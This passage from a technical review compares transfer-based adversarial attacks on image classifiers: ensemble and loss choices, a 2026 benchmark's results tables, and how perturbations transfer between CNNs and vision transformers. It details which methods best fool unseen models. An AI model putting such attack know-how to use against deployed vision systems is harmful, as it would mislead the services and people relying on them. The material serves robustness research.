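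The trend depended on the optimiser. With momentum and plain averaging, success still rose with more surrogates but was lower, and the average gradient shrank towards zero as the ensemble grew to 30. SVRE and CWA avoided this shrinkage. Liu, Chen and colleagues say the shrinkage stalls the optimisation. But the sign update ignores the gradient's size, so a more likely problem is that the signs reflect chance differences between the networks when their gradients nearly cancel.

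Large ensembles take a lot of time and memory because each step normally needs a gradient from every network. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) proposes the Selective Ensemble Attack, which uses a different subset of the surrogates at each step. With momentum, a plain ensemble of four surrogates had an average success rate of 45.2% over eight target models, and a plain ensemble of three averaged 40.6%. Using three of the four at each step also gave 45.2%, with 13.3 GB of memory instead of 18.4 GB. Using two at each step gave 44.4% and cut the running time from 5.4 minutes to 3.1. Success fell from 29.9% to 29.7% on ViT and from 33.9% to 32.7% on Swin.

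## All objectives on the same target models: a 2026 benchmark

Most of the comparisons so far come from papers that propose one of the attacks they compare, and each paper uses its own surrogates, step counts and input transformations. Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark evaluates more than a hundred attacks with one common test. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) had done something similar with more than 30 methods.

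The benchmark uses the 1,000 competition images with assigned target classes, reduced from 299 × 299 pixels to 224 × 224. ResNet-50 is the usual surrogate. The other undefended networks are three CNNs (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four networks that use self-attention (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). All four are called transformers here, although Visformer is a hybrid. The benchmark also includes five defences: an adversarially trained network, a classifier that votes over noisy copies of the image, and three systems that try to clean the image first.

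Untargeted attacks run for ten steps and targeted ones for 300, all within the usual perturbation limit of 16/255. Attacks that change the loss, the input or the set of surrogates also use momentum, unless they replace the optimiser.

Wang and colleagues report one average per attack across all 13 networks. That average includes ResNet-50 itself, which most attacks fool almost every time, so the tables below give separate means for the unseen CNNs and the transformers.

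### Untargeted results

| Attack | What it changes | ResNet-50 itself | Three unseen CNNs | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Nothing (plain cross-entropy) | 99.6% | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| Momentum | Gradient | 99.9% | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| Fuzziness-tuned | Class-score loss | 100.0% | 47.6% | 22.3% |
| FIA | Feature loss | 98.0% | 59.1% | 24.7% |
| ILA | Feature loss | 98.7% | 55.6% | 25.1% |
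| RPA | Feature loss | 95.1% | 82.7% | 52.2% |
| P2FA | Feature loss | 100.0% | 93.2% | 69.5% |
| BFA | Feature loss | 98.4% | 90.4% | 73.5% |
| MEF | Gradient | 99.3% | 93.6% | 81.6% |
| L2T | Input | 99.5% | 93.3% | 79.6% |
| OPS | Input | 99.8% | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Plain ensemble | Surrogates (all four CNNs) | 99.4% | none left | 54.4% |

On transformers, the feature losses range from barely better than cross-entropy to more than three times as successful. FIA gains two points on average, and on ViT it does slightly worse than cross-entropy with momentum (12.6% against 14.5%).

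FIA's result looks too low. In Luo and colleagues' tests from Inception-v3, it beat cross-entropy on transformers by about 25 points and came within about three points of RPA, a close variant. In the benchmark, RPA succeeds about twice as often as FIA. An earlier release of the benchmark's code library, *TransferAttack* (Wang, Yin and colleagues), includes results with ResNet-18 as the surrogate. There FIA fell below cross-entropy with momentum on every unseen undefended network. FIA depends heavily on the layer, so a poor choice of layer for the ResNets is a likely cause. (The paper also gives FIA an overall average of 38.6%, although its 13 figures average 41.0%.)

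Only one row tests a modified loss on the class scores, Yang and colleagues' fuzziness tuning. It beat cross-entropy throughout their own comparisons but is marginally behind it here. The benchmark doesn't include the Carlini-Wagner or relative losses, so it can't confirm the small differences that Zhang and colleagues found between them.

The three most successful attacks on transformers in the table all use cross-entropy as the loss. MEF searches for a perturbation around which the loss stays high, so that small changes do not undo it. L2T learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step. OPS combines many transformations with random perturbations and accumulates the gradients. An attacker can therefore do better with cross-entropy and a good optimisation procedure than with any feature loss in the benchmark, at least when compute is unlimited.

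In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) retested existing attacks on a wider range of architectures and found no adversarial example that transferred to all popular models. On the eight undefended networks in the benchmark, OPS's failure rates add up to 24.8%, so at least 75% of its images must fool all eight, even if no two failures fell on the same image. The two sets of networks differ, but universal transfer across a mixed set now looks achievable.

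### Ensembles and weighting

Attacking four CNNs at once raises success on transformers from 22.8% to 54.4% without changing the loss. Averaged over all 13 networks, this equally weighted ensemble reaches 66.8%, compared with 67.1% for AdaEA, 66.2% for SVRE, 65.3% for SMER and 59.7% for CWA. On transformers alone, CWA falls to 39.7%, and the other three are within a point of the equally weighted ensemble. These figures don't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that equal weighting is "suboptimal" and that the four more elaborate methods outperform it. The choice of surrogates may partly explain the results, because the gains that AdaEA and CWA showed on transformers came from ensembles that already included a transformer.

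Sampling a network's weights from an approximate posterior gives the best result in the ensemble table, 71.0% on transformers. The table's heading lists all four CNNs as surrogates, but this method probably used ResNet-50 alone. Its targeted version succeeds on 97.1% of images against ResNet-50 but only 39.4% against Inception-v3, which is hard to explain if both were surrogates.

If so, many versions of one network beat four separately trained networks, contrary to Chen, Zhang and colleagues' view that variants of an existing surrogate are usually less effective. Their view does hold for Ghost Networks, which makes its variants with dropout and altered shortcut connections and averages 24.7% on transformers. The posterior method may do better because it fine-tunes the network to find its samples.

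### Targeted results

| Attack | What it changes | ResNet-50 itself | Three unseen CNNs | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poincaré and triplet | Class-score loss | 100.0% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Logit | Class-score loss | 57.2% | 19.6% | 10.8% |
| Logit Margin | Class-score loss | 56.5% | 20.0% | 10.2% |
| Feature-space fine-tuning | Feature loss | 97.3% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| CFM | Surrogate's features | 99.1% | 54.7% | 42.4% |
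| BFA | Feature loss | 24.8% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| OPS | Input | 84.4% | 24.3% | 23.2% |
| Everywhere | Input | 99.8% | 60.5% | 49.1% |
| L2T | Input | 100.0% | 82.8% | 73.7% |

BFA, the best feature loss against transformers in the untargeted test, fails on three-quarters of the images even against its own surrogate. Its loss, like that of FIA, was not designed to strengthen the features of a chosen wrong class.

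For input transformations too, success in untargeted attacks is a poor guide to success in targeted ones, and vice versa. OPS beats L2T by 15 points on transformers when any error counts, but trails it by 50 points when the attack must produce a specific label.

L2T, a transformation borrowed from untargeted attacks, beats the Everywhere attack on all seven unseen undefended networks. Everywhere was designed for targeted attacks and attacks many local regions of the image at once. Across all 13 networks, the five borrowed methods average 32% and the four designed for targeted attacks average 21%. These results also fit poorly with Wang and colleagues' summary of this group, which is that methods designed for targeted attacks generally do better than borrowed ones and that Everywhere is the strongest.

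Part of that gap may come from an error in the OPS row. No other attack in this group produces the target class more than 0.2% of the time on the adversarially trained network, but OPS is listed at 45.2%, far above its 13.0% on ViT. Its rates on the other defences are also unusually high. The most likely explanation is that someone counted every wrong label as a success in those five columns. Leaving OPS out lowers the average for borrowed methods to about 30%, still above the average for purpose-built ones.

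The table for targeted losses has no row for ordinary cross-entropy, so it can't show how much the logit loss or its calibrated versions improve on the loss they were meant to replace. That was the main question in Zhao and colleagues' paper.

### The dispute over features and logits

Wang and colleagues infer "a clear hierarchy" from the targeted results, in which changing intermediate representations consistently works better than changing the output logits. They classify three methods as feature-based (the Poincaré and triplet loss, feature-space fine-tuning and CFM) and two as logit-based (the logit loss and Logit Margin).

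Two of the three feature methods score below both logit methods. The logit loss beats fine-tuning on all seven unseen undefended networks, with 22.8% against 11.5% on VGG-16 and 10.5% against 7.4% on Swin. It also beats the Poincaré and triplet loss on all seven. Fine-tuning averages 13.3% overall, below the logit loss at 14.8%, even though the average includes fine-tuning's 97.3% on the surrogate.

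The Poincaré and triplet loss is also wrongly grouped with the feature objectives. It acts on the logits, as Wang and colleagues describe. Moving it to the logit group would improve the feature average, but fine-tuning would still be a counterexample.

CFM is far ahead, but as Byun and colleagues designed it, it uses the logit loss. Its lead therefore shows that feature mixing is valuable and is not evidence against optimising logits. Liang and colleagues also built their own mixing method on the logit loss, which they considered the most effective framework for targeted transfer.

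Fine-tuning may have scored low because of the initial attack it was applied to. The benchmark paper does not specify which loss that attack used. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, even with fine-tuning, cross-entropy transferred less well from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 than the logit attack did without it. If the benchmark fine-tuned a cross-entropy attack, the low score is roughly as expected.

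Fine-tuning did better in the earlier ResNet-18 results in *TransferAttack*. It averaged 28.1% on three unseen CNNs, compared with 23.5% for the logit loss, and 5.3% compared with 4.2% on transformers, though it was slightly behind on ViT and PiT. The Poincaré and triplet loss also came last in those results. The order of fine-tuning and the logit loss therefore depends on the surrogate or the settings, but CFM outperforms both with either surrogate.

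### Why the logit loss fails on its own surrogate

With full access to the network, 300 steps and a perturbation limit of 16/255, the logit loss reaches a targeted success rate of 57.2%, and Weng and colleagues' Logit Margin reaches 56.5%. Both rates are low, since a targeted attack should almost always succeed under these conditions.

Transfer has changed as well, but not uniformly. This table compares the benchmark with earlier results from ResNet-50, also after 300 steps:

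| Attack | Target model | Earlier papers | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poincaré and triplet | VGG-16 | 34.4% | 5.0% |
| Logit | VGG-16 | 62.7% | 22.8% |
| Logit | Inception-v3 | 9.4% | 19.4% |
| Logit | ViT | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| CFM | Inception-v3 | 65.5% | 46.9% |
| CFM | ViT | 4.3% | 21.6% |

Step size is the easiest explanation to rule out. The benchmark uses 1.6/255 and Zhao and colleagues used 2/255, so a colour value needs ten steps instead of eight to reach the limit. With 300 steps, this difference should hardly matter, and other losses reach nearly 100% on ResNet-50 under the same settings.

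Missing input transformations could explain some of the lost transfer. Zhao and colleagues found that targeted attacks transferred poorly without random resizing. By default, the benchmark runs new losses with momentum alone, and the paper does not list the transformations each attack used. Their absence could explain why the Poincaré and triplet loss succeeds every time on ResNet-50 but rarely on VGG-16. It would not explain the logit loss's results, because removing transformations should make the surrogate easier to fool.

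Adding transformations can lower an attack's success on the surrogate. Jiang and Chen (*The Scissors Effect*, 2026) point out that Xie and colleagues had already seen white-box success fall as they applied random resizing more often. But the drop is usually small. The benchmark's untargeted attack with random resizing fools ResNet-50 98.7% of the time, and a targeted attack that renders the image onto three-dimensional objects reaches 98.8%.

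The newer ResNet weights that Wang and colleagues recommend are a more plausible explanation. A ResNet-50 trained with stronger data augmentation may have less in common with an old network such as VGG-16 and more with ViT, which would match the direction of the changes for VGG-16 and ViT in the table. But different versions of the target models could produce the same pattern.

New weights could also make the logit loss less effective on the surrogate itself. The loss doesn't suppress competing logits, so on a network where these rise along with the target's, the target may never rank first. Yet CFM normally uses the same loss and reaches 99.1%, even though its random mixing should make the task harder. Unless the benchmark ran CFM with a different loss or different weights, the logit loss and the new weights together can't be the whole cause.

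Another possibility is that the images were made with one set of ResNet-50 weights and tested on another, which would make the 57.2% a transfer rate between two versions of the model. Some of the benchmark's other attacks are described as using a specially trained surrogate, and their success on the standard ResNet-50 drops in a similar way. Images made on one such ResNet surrogate fool the standard model only 68.7% of the time in an untargeted attack. There is no direct evidence of a mismatch in the two logit rows. In the earlier ResNet-18 results, the logit loss reached 99.0% on its own surrogate and Logit Margin reached 100.0%, so the problem is probably specific to the ResNet-50 runs and not a general fault in the code.

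Rerunning the logit loss with both sets of weights, with and without resizing, would be an easy way to settle the question. Until someone does this, the benchmark's figures for these two losses are weak evidence of how well they transfer.

*BlackboxBench* (2023) also reports poor targeted transfer. Existing attacks rarely produced the chosen class on unseen models, even with extra iterations, the logit loss and a larger perturbation limit. The exception was attacks that tune the surrogate model, which greatly narrowed the gap with untargeted success. Tuning the surrogate also helped in Wang and colleagues' targeted test, where posterior sampling averages 40.7% on transformers. A plain ensemble of CNNs averages 0.6%, although it produces the target class almost every time on three of its four surrogates.

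### Weak baselines and unequal compute

Wang and colleagues found that several newer attacks do not beat older ones of the same kind, and they blame unfair comparisons in the original papers. Their example is variance tuning, a 2021 method that corrects each gradient using nearby images and averages 52.7% over the 13 networks. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after it, ten score lower. Researchers who compare a new method only with plain momentum can easily miss this. Similarly, some papers on input transformations used gradient-based attacks as baselines, even though transformations often do better.

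Fixing the number of steps does not equalise compute either. Momentum computes one gradient per step, while many recent attacks average the gradients of several altered copies. In the benchmark, for example, DIM uses one randomly resized and padded copy of the image per step and succeeds on 40.5% of images against transformers. DEM uses several copies with different amounts of resizing and reaches 65.3%. Most later transformation attacks are more elaborate than DEM, but several of them score lower.

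Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report how much computation their attacks use in future papers, but their own tables give neither running times nor gradient counts. So it is unclear how much of OPS's lead over BFA, for instance, would remain if both attacks used the same amount of computation.

They also warn against comparing attacks across categories, because an attacker can use a loss, a transformation and an ensemble together. They recommend comparing attacks within a category and then checking how well methods from different categories combine. The benchmark does not test combinations, which limits what it can show about objectives. BFA's 73.5% and OPS's 94.8% on transformers are scores for complete attacks, and running OPS with BFA's loss would be more informative about the loss than either score.

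### Saved images

Many experiments pass the perturbed image directly from the attack to the target model as decimal numbers. A real attacker usually has to save the image as a file, which stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Suppose a value starts at 100, then moves up by 1.6 in each of six steps and down by 1.6 in each of four. It ends at 103.2, which is rounded to 103 when the image is saved.

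Wang and colleagues recommend saving images before testing them and suggest PNG or JPG. PNG adds no loss beyond the rounding, but JPG compression discards fine detail and may remove part of the perturbation with it. Researchers should therefore report which format they used.

### Errors that were there before the attack

Images that a target model misclassifies even without an attack can inflate the benchmark's untargeted success rates. This effect may be large for the adversarially trained network, where plain I-FGSM has a success rate of 39.7% and BFA 44.6%. The gap between the two attacks is 4.9 points, compared with 67 on Swin. Most of the 39.7% are probably images the network already gets wrong, which is also consistent with its near-zero targeted success rates.

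*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) proposes testing only on images that every system in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack. The choice of images can affect the result. In Jiang and Chen's tests with an adversarially trained surrogate, random resizing lowered attack success on ConvNeXt by 16.2 points across all images and by 19.0 points across only those ConvNeXt had classified correctly.

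*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also proposes lowering the limit for untargeted attacks from 16/255 to 4/255, because large distortions can cause errors without exploiting any weakness that the networks share. A tighter limit would also separate attacks that now score close to 100%. For targeted attacks, the paper recommends keeping the limit at 16/255, since most of them almost never succeed at 4/255.

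### One surrogate for every attack

Running everything on the same ResNet-50 makes the comparison tidy, but the ranking may not hold for other surrogates. Jiang and Chen kept the attack fixed and changed only the surrogate's training. They used momentum with ten steps of 2/255 and averaged untargeted success over Inception-v3, ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt:

| Surrogate | Without random resizing | With random resizing |
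|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 44.0% | 58.6% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 65.7% |

Random resizing improves the ordinary surrogate's results by almost 15 points and worsens the adversarially trained surrogate's by about ten. Jiang and Chen suggest as a possible mechanism that resizing averages away gradient noise, of which adversarially trained networks have little. The effect nearly disappeared on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes.

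The adversarially trained surrogate is better in both columns, so a benchmark that uses only ordinary surrogates understates what a transfer attack can do. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) models attack and defence as a game. In that game, letting the attacker choose a defended surrogate as well as an undefended one increased the expected loss of accuracy on ImageNet by a factor of 2.15, although the absolute difference was only 4.22 percentage points.

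Even baseline success rates vary between laboratories. With the same perturbation limit and number of steps, a momentum attack from an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled ViT on 34.9% of images in Jiang and Chen's tests and 14.5% in Wang and colleagues' tests. The step sizes and images differed, and the weights may have too. That 20-point gap is ten times FIA's average gain over cross-entropy on transformers in the benchmark, so comparing figures from separate papers can't establish small differences between losses.

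## How attacks transfer between CNNs, ViT, Swin and hybrids

Most of the tests so far used a single surrogate, usually ResNet-50. If adversarial images made on ResNet-50 rarely fool ViT, ViT may resist attacks from any source, or it may only be unlike ResNet-50. Researchers can distinguish these two explanations by making adversarial images on many networks and testing each set on all the other networks.

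Such tests also help separate three claims that people often merge. The evidence mostly supports the claim that attacks made on CNNs rarely fool transformers, is mixed on whether attacks made on transformers transfer poorly, and contradicts the claim that transformers are robust in general.

### The 2021 matrices

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, tested seven ImageNet networks against one another. For each pair, they used 1,000 images that both networks classified correctly. They ran a single-step attack, a plain iterative attack and a momentum attack, all with a limit of about 16/255, and reported whichever transferred best. These are the results for six of the networks:

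| Surrogate | ViT-B | ViT-L | BiT-50 | BiT-152 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | – | 89.1% | 40.8% | 27.4% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| ViT-L | 90.9% | – | 40.0% | 26.9% | 43.7% | 40.8% |
| BiT-50 | 9.8% | 8.4% | – | 24.9% | 24.7% | 18.7% |
| BiT-152 | 8.2% | 7.6% | 28.0% | – | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 18.8% | 55.3% | 24.4% | – | 86.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9% | 22.1% | 54.1% | 26.8% | 89.4% | – |

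ViT-B has 12 layers and ViT-L has 24. The BiT ("Big Transfer") models are ResNets trained like ViT, first on a much larger image collection and then on ImageNet.

Adversarial images made on one of the two ViTs fool the other about 90% of the time, and the same is true of the two ordinary ResNets. Transfer between ViTs and ResNets is much lower and depends on the direction. Images made on ViT-B fool ResNet-50 44.0% of the time, compared with 23.8% in the reverse direction.

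BiT-152 is a CNN, yet images crafted on ResNet-50 fool it hardly more often than they fool ViT-B. Images crafted on either of the two BiT models also fool the other only 25% to 28% of the time, which Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge as an exception. So a network without self-attention can still be hard to fool with images from ResNet-50, and a shared architecture does not guarantee high transfer.

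*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi et al., 2021) found a similar pattern with a single-step attack at several perturbation limits. Attacks transferred well between networks with similar structures, and adversarial images made on ViTs caused more errors in CNNs than those made on CNNs caused in ViTs. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) reported the same asymmetry for hybrids: attacks transferred from hybrids to CNNs but not from CNNs to hybrids. Transfer also dropped between the large and small models of one family.

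### Patch size, model size and image size

Attacks may transfer poorly even between two ViTs if their patch sizes differ. Mahmood and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255. Adversarial images made on ViT-B with 16-pixel patches fooled ViT-L with the same patch size 88.9% of the time, but fooled ViT-B with 32-pixel patches only 57.1% of the time. Changing the patch size reduced transfer more than doubling the number of layers did. The effect was weaker in the other direction, where images made on ViT-B with 32-pixel patches fooled the 16-pixel version 84.1% of the time. The ordering was the same on CIFAR-100.

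Input image size also affects transfer. The seventh network in the ImageNet test was a ViT-L that takes 512 × 512 pixel images and splits them into 1,024 patches instead of 196. Attacks generated on it fooled the standard ViT-L 43.4% of the time. They fooled ViT-B (28.0%) about as often as they fooled ResNet-50 (28.4%).

In 2023, Yu and colleagues made attacks on seven surrogates and tested them on 18 target models. They also found that patch size mattered more than model size, especially between transformers. Transformers with the same patch size fooled each other very often, but the surrogate's patch size had no consistent effect on CNN targets. These are some of their untargeted results for a plain iterative attack, alone and with random resizing:

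| Target model | ResNet-50, plain | ResNet-50, resizing | ViT-B, plain | ViT-B, resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.9% | 76.3% | 17.0% | 38.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 49.0% | 85.4% | 11.4% | 38.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 12.2% | 43.5% | 7.8% | 31.8% |
| ViT-S | 3.8% | 12.1% | 57.6% | 87.8% |
| ViT-L | 1.0% | 2.9% | 36.4% | 78.6% |
| DeiT-T | 8.2% | 18.9% | 25.6% | 53.1% |
| DeiT-S | 3.2% | 9.8% | 27.6% | 60.3% |
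| DeiT-B | 2.4% | 7.1% | 29.5% | 63.8% |
| Swin-B | 2.9% | 8.8% | 14.0% | 53.4% |

The plain attack from ViT-B transfers better to DeiT than to Swin, as the models' designs would suggest. With random resizing, however, adversarial images made on ViT-B fool Swin-B as often as they fool DeiT-T, and more often than they fool any of the CNNs.

Yu and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to fool. The results for attacks from ResNet-50 support this, but attacks from ViT-B succeed slightly more often on larger DeiTs than on smaller ones. DeiT-B has the same number of layers as ViT-B and is about the same size, so similarity to the surrogate may matter more here than size alone.

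The choice of images may also exaggerate the effect of size. Yu and colleagues used only images that all seven surrogates classified correctly. The surrogates included ViT-B, DeiT-B and Swin-B but not the smaller transformers, so some of DeiT-T's 8.2% may be errors it made before the attack. However, ViT-L was not a surrogate either, and it was still the hardest target for attacks from ResNet-50.

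The best attack can also change with the type of target. With ResNet-50 as the source model, LinBP, which skips nonlinear layers when computing gradients, beat SGM, which favours the shortcut connections, on every unseen CNN but lost to it on all seven transformers. With DenseNet-121 as the source, Huang and colleagues' intermediate-level attack also beat SGM on CNNs and lost to it on transformers. A researcher who tests only on CNNs could easily choose the wrong attack for ViT.

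### Comparing the two directions

ViT-B's plain attack does worse on CNNs than ResNet-50's, which supports the claim that transformer-made attacks transfer poorly. Stronger attacks give a different result. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, compared seven untargeted attacks, all with the usual limit of 16/255:

| Attack | Inception-v3 to ViT-B | ViT-B to Inception-v3 | Inception-v3 to ResNet-101 | ViT-B to ResNet-101 |
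|---|---|---|---|---|
| GI-MI | 20.4% | 66.6% | 59.7% | 75.6% |
| RAP | 23.7% | 73.5% | 76.7% | 82.9% |
| MuMoDIG | 30.7% | 71.3% | 71.8% | 76.6% |
| NCS | 39.4% | 75.2% | 73.8% | 78.9% |
| FGSRA | 44.8% | 74.8% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| PGN | 50.7% | 79.8% | 81.6% | 84.4% |
| AFA | 56.7% | 84.1% | 87.7% | 88.2% |

AFA, the paper's own attack, searches for a perturbation around which both the loss and its gradient change little, on the theory that such a perturbation depends less on the details of the surrogate. At each of its ten steps, it samples 20 nearby images and computes four gradients for each, for a total of 800 gradients, compared with ten for plain I-FGSM.

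Attacks from ViT-B to Inception-v3 succeed 27 to 50 percentage points more often than the same attacks in reverse. Images made on Inception-v3 still fool ResNet-101 60% to 88% of the time, so the gap is not simply due to Inception-v3 being a bad surrogate. With all seven attacks, images made on ViT-B fool ResNet-101 even more often. Against Inception-v3, ResNet-50 is a better surrogate than ViT-B for six of the seven attacks, so ViT-B's advantage over CNN surrogates depends on the CNN.

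The figures include images that the target model already misclassified, but those errors are unlikely to explain such large gaps. More importantly, one ViT cannot represent all transformers. When Zhang and colleagues used the small Swin-T as the surrogate, attack success against Inception-v3 ranged from 49.5% with GI-MI to 87.1% with AFA.

ViT was also the better surrogate in Yu and colleagues' strictest test. With random resizing, 5.56% of images made on ViT-B fooled all 18 networks, compared with 0.68% of those made on ResNet-50. Seven of the 18 networks are transformers, which gives ViT-B an advantage. Both figures contradict the paper's statement that no adversarial example transferred to all the models.

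### White-box attacks on transformers

Transformers are still not robust, because an attacker with full access to the network can fool a ViT about as reliably as a CNN. Mahmood and colleagues measured 0.0% accuracy for both ViT-B and ResNet-50 under the plain iterative and momentum attacks at the usual perturbation limit.

Surviving a single-step attack is poor evidence of robustness. ViT-B kept more accuracy than ResNet-50 under their single-step attack (23.1% against 11.8%), but BiT-152, a CNN, kept 60.9%. BiT-152, too, fell to 0.0% under the iterative attacks.

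Shao and colleagues do conclude that ViTs are more robust than CNNs, based mainly on much smaller perturbations. They used AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks, and measured how often each network still gave the right label:

| Network | Limit 0.26/255 | Limit 0.77/255 | Limit 1.3/255 | Limit 2.6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 48.1% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B | 39.8% | 5.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
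| Swin-S | 7.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16 | 16.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNeXt-50, a ResNet variant | 13.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The ViTs have an advantage only against tiny perturbations. The smallest perturbation limit is about a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale, so saving the image as an ordinary PNG would round the perturbation away. At 2.6/255, less than a sixth of the usual limit for transfer attacks, every network in the table fails completely. Swin-S does worse than both CNNs even at the smallest limit, so not all transformers share the advantage.

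Low transfer does not guarantee safety either, because a different perturbation may fool both networks. Mahmood and colleagues considered a defence that classifies each input with either a ViT-L or BiT-152, chosen at random. Adversarial images made using only the ViT-L fool it every time and fool BiT-152 in 26.3% of cases, so they succeed about 63% of the time on average. The researchers' own attack, SAGA, adds the two networks' gradients after multiplying the ViT's gradient by a map of its attention, and it succeeded 91.8% of the time on ImageNet.

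SAGA needs access to both networks. The same defence raised accuracy on ImageNet by 32.1 points against an attacker who could only query the system, up to 10,000 times per image. Differences between networks can therefore help a defender who keeps the models secret, even though each model is easy to fool on its own.

### The Everywhere Attack and the ranking of transformers

Targeted attacks show larger relative differences between transformers. *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) is based on the observation that different networks often rely on different parts of an image to recognize the same target class. If an attack makes the surrogate detect a marmoset in one region, the target model may rely on another. The method therefore tries to put evidence for the target class in many regions at once.

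It divides the image into a 4 × 4 grid. At each step it picks nine of the 16 blocks at random and makes nine new images, each showing one block with the rest filled in with the dataset's average colour. It then optimises the targeted loss on these nine images and the full image together. The scheme works with any of the usual losses. The table gives targeted success after 200 steps with the logit loss, first alone and then with the Everywhere scheme:

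| Surrogate | ViT-B | PiT-B | Swin | Visformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.7%, 9.2% | 6.0%, 13.4% | 13.4%, 28.8% | 16.0%, 32.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.5%, 6.2% | 4.7%, 8.9% | 10.5%, 23.8% | 23.5%, 37.4% |
| VGG-16 | 0.2%, 1.2% | 1.4%, 4.4% | 6.5%, 13.1% | 6.7%, 17.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.3%, 0.8% | 0.6%, 0.7% | 0.2%, 3.4% | 1.0%, 1.5% |

Swin was tested separately. For the other three models, the researchers reduced the images from 299 to 224 pixels, so small differences between Swin and Visformer may not be meaningful.

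Zeng and colleagues say that the scheme helps more on transformers than on CNNs, and suggest that attacking block by block suits the way a transformer processes an image. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the gain on ViT is large in relative terms, from 2.7% to 9.2%, but in percentage points it is the smallest among the seven target models tested.

The evidence for how the Everywhere scheme works is also incomplete. It comes from comparing the surrogate, VGG-16, with three other CNNs using Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions most important for a given class. With cross-entropy alone, VGG-16's highlighted area covered 37.8% of ResNet-50's, and the Everywhere scheme raised this to 64.5%. But a VGG-16 map that covered the whole image would score 100%, so the increase may only reflect a larger highlighted area. The scheme also processes ten images at each step instead of one, and the comparison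 does not give the baseline the same computation.

The scheme also improved transfer to a commercial system, Google Cloud Vision. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it raised the number of targeted successes out of 100 from 6 to 11 with the logit loss and from 26 to 47 with clean feature mixing.

Among ViT, PiT, Swin and Visformer, ViT is usually the hardest to fool with attacks generated on a CNN. PiT is next, and Swin and Visformer are considerably easier. The order was broadly the same in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark for plain I-FGSM attacks from ResNet-50. Swin is easier to fool than Visformer in some tests and harder in others.

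Yu and colleagues' results are an exception. Their plain attack from ResNet-50 fooled Swin-B only 2.9% of the time, barely more than ViT-B (2.3%). With momentum, it fooled Swin-B slightly less often than ViT-B (5.5% against 6.2%). Model size may partly explain this, since Swin-B has about three times as many parameters as Swin-T. Zeng and colleagues do not say which version of Swin they attacked.

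The ranking also mixes CNNs and transformers. Attacks made on ResNet-50 with the logit loss alone reached the target class on Inception-v3 only 9.1% of the time, less often than on Swin or Visformer. Some hybrids are also hard to fool. In Mahmood and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, images made on BiT-50 fooled a hybrid of ResNet-50 and a ViT 4.7% of the time, compared with 10.9% for ViT-B.

With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, attacks using the logit loss reach the target class on Visformer more than nine times as often as on ViT. Zeng and colleagues do not explain this difference and say only that it "deserves future study".

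## Explanations for the resistance of transformers, and how they have been tested

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why perturbations made on a CNN often fail on a ViT. The two kinds of network may rely on different spatial frequencies, global attention may dilute local disturbances, the ViT's patches may not line up with the patterns that convolutions produce, or the networks may be trained differently. Most tests of these explanations attack the transformer directly, with full access to it. These tests measure what the transformer is sensitive to, but a transfer test is needed to determine whether that sensitivity explains why CNN-made perturbations fail.

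### Spatial frequency

Shao and colleagues argue that CNNs depend more than ViTs on high frequencies. A perturbation made on a CNN would then consist largely of patterns that matter little to ViT. To test the difference in sensitivity, they made perturbations on each network with 40 steps of an iterative attack, separated the frequencies, and added back only the low or the high ones. These are the accuracies that remained at a limit of 2.6/255:

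| Network | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | Whole perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.8% | 33.4% | 0.9% |
| ViT-L | 50.2% | 47.5% | 1.8% |
| ViT-B on top of ResNet layers | 79.0% | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 60.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 76.4% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 59.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% |

The high frequencies alone make ResNeXt-50 misclassify almost all the images, but ViT-B still classifies a third of them correctly. Putting ResNet layers in front of ViT-B removes most of this resistance. MLP-Mixer also lacks it, even though it splits images into patches as ViT-B does.

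The columns are not directly comparable. The low-frequency filter keeps 2% of the frequency components and the high-frequency filter keeps 73%, while the remaining quarter passes through neither. Each network was also tested on its own perturbations. A more direct test would filter perturbations made on a ResNet and measure how well each band fools ViT.

Heatmaps from Aldahdooh and colleagues seem to contradict the frequency explanation. Perturbations made on ResNet-50 were concentrated at low frequencies, while those made on ViT were spread across the spectrum. But the pattern varied with the attack, and a heatmap shows where a perturbation's energy lies, not which part of it changes the label. They also found that JPEG compression and smoothing, which mainly remove high frequencies, did little to undo attacks on plain ViTs, which fits the frequency explanation better.

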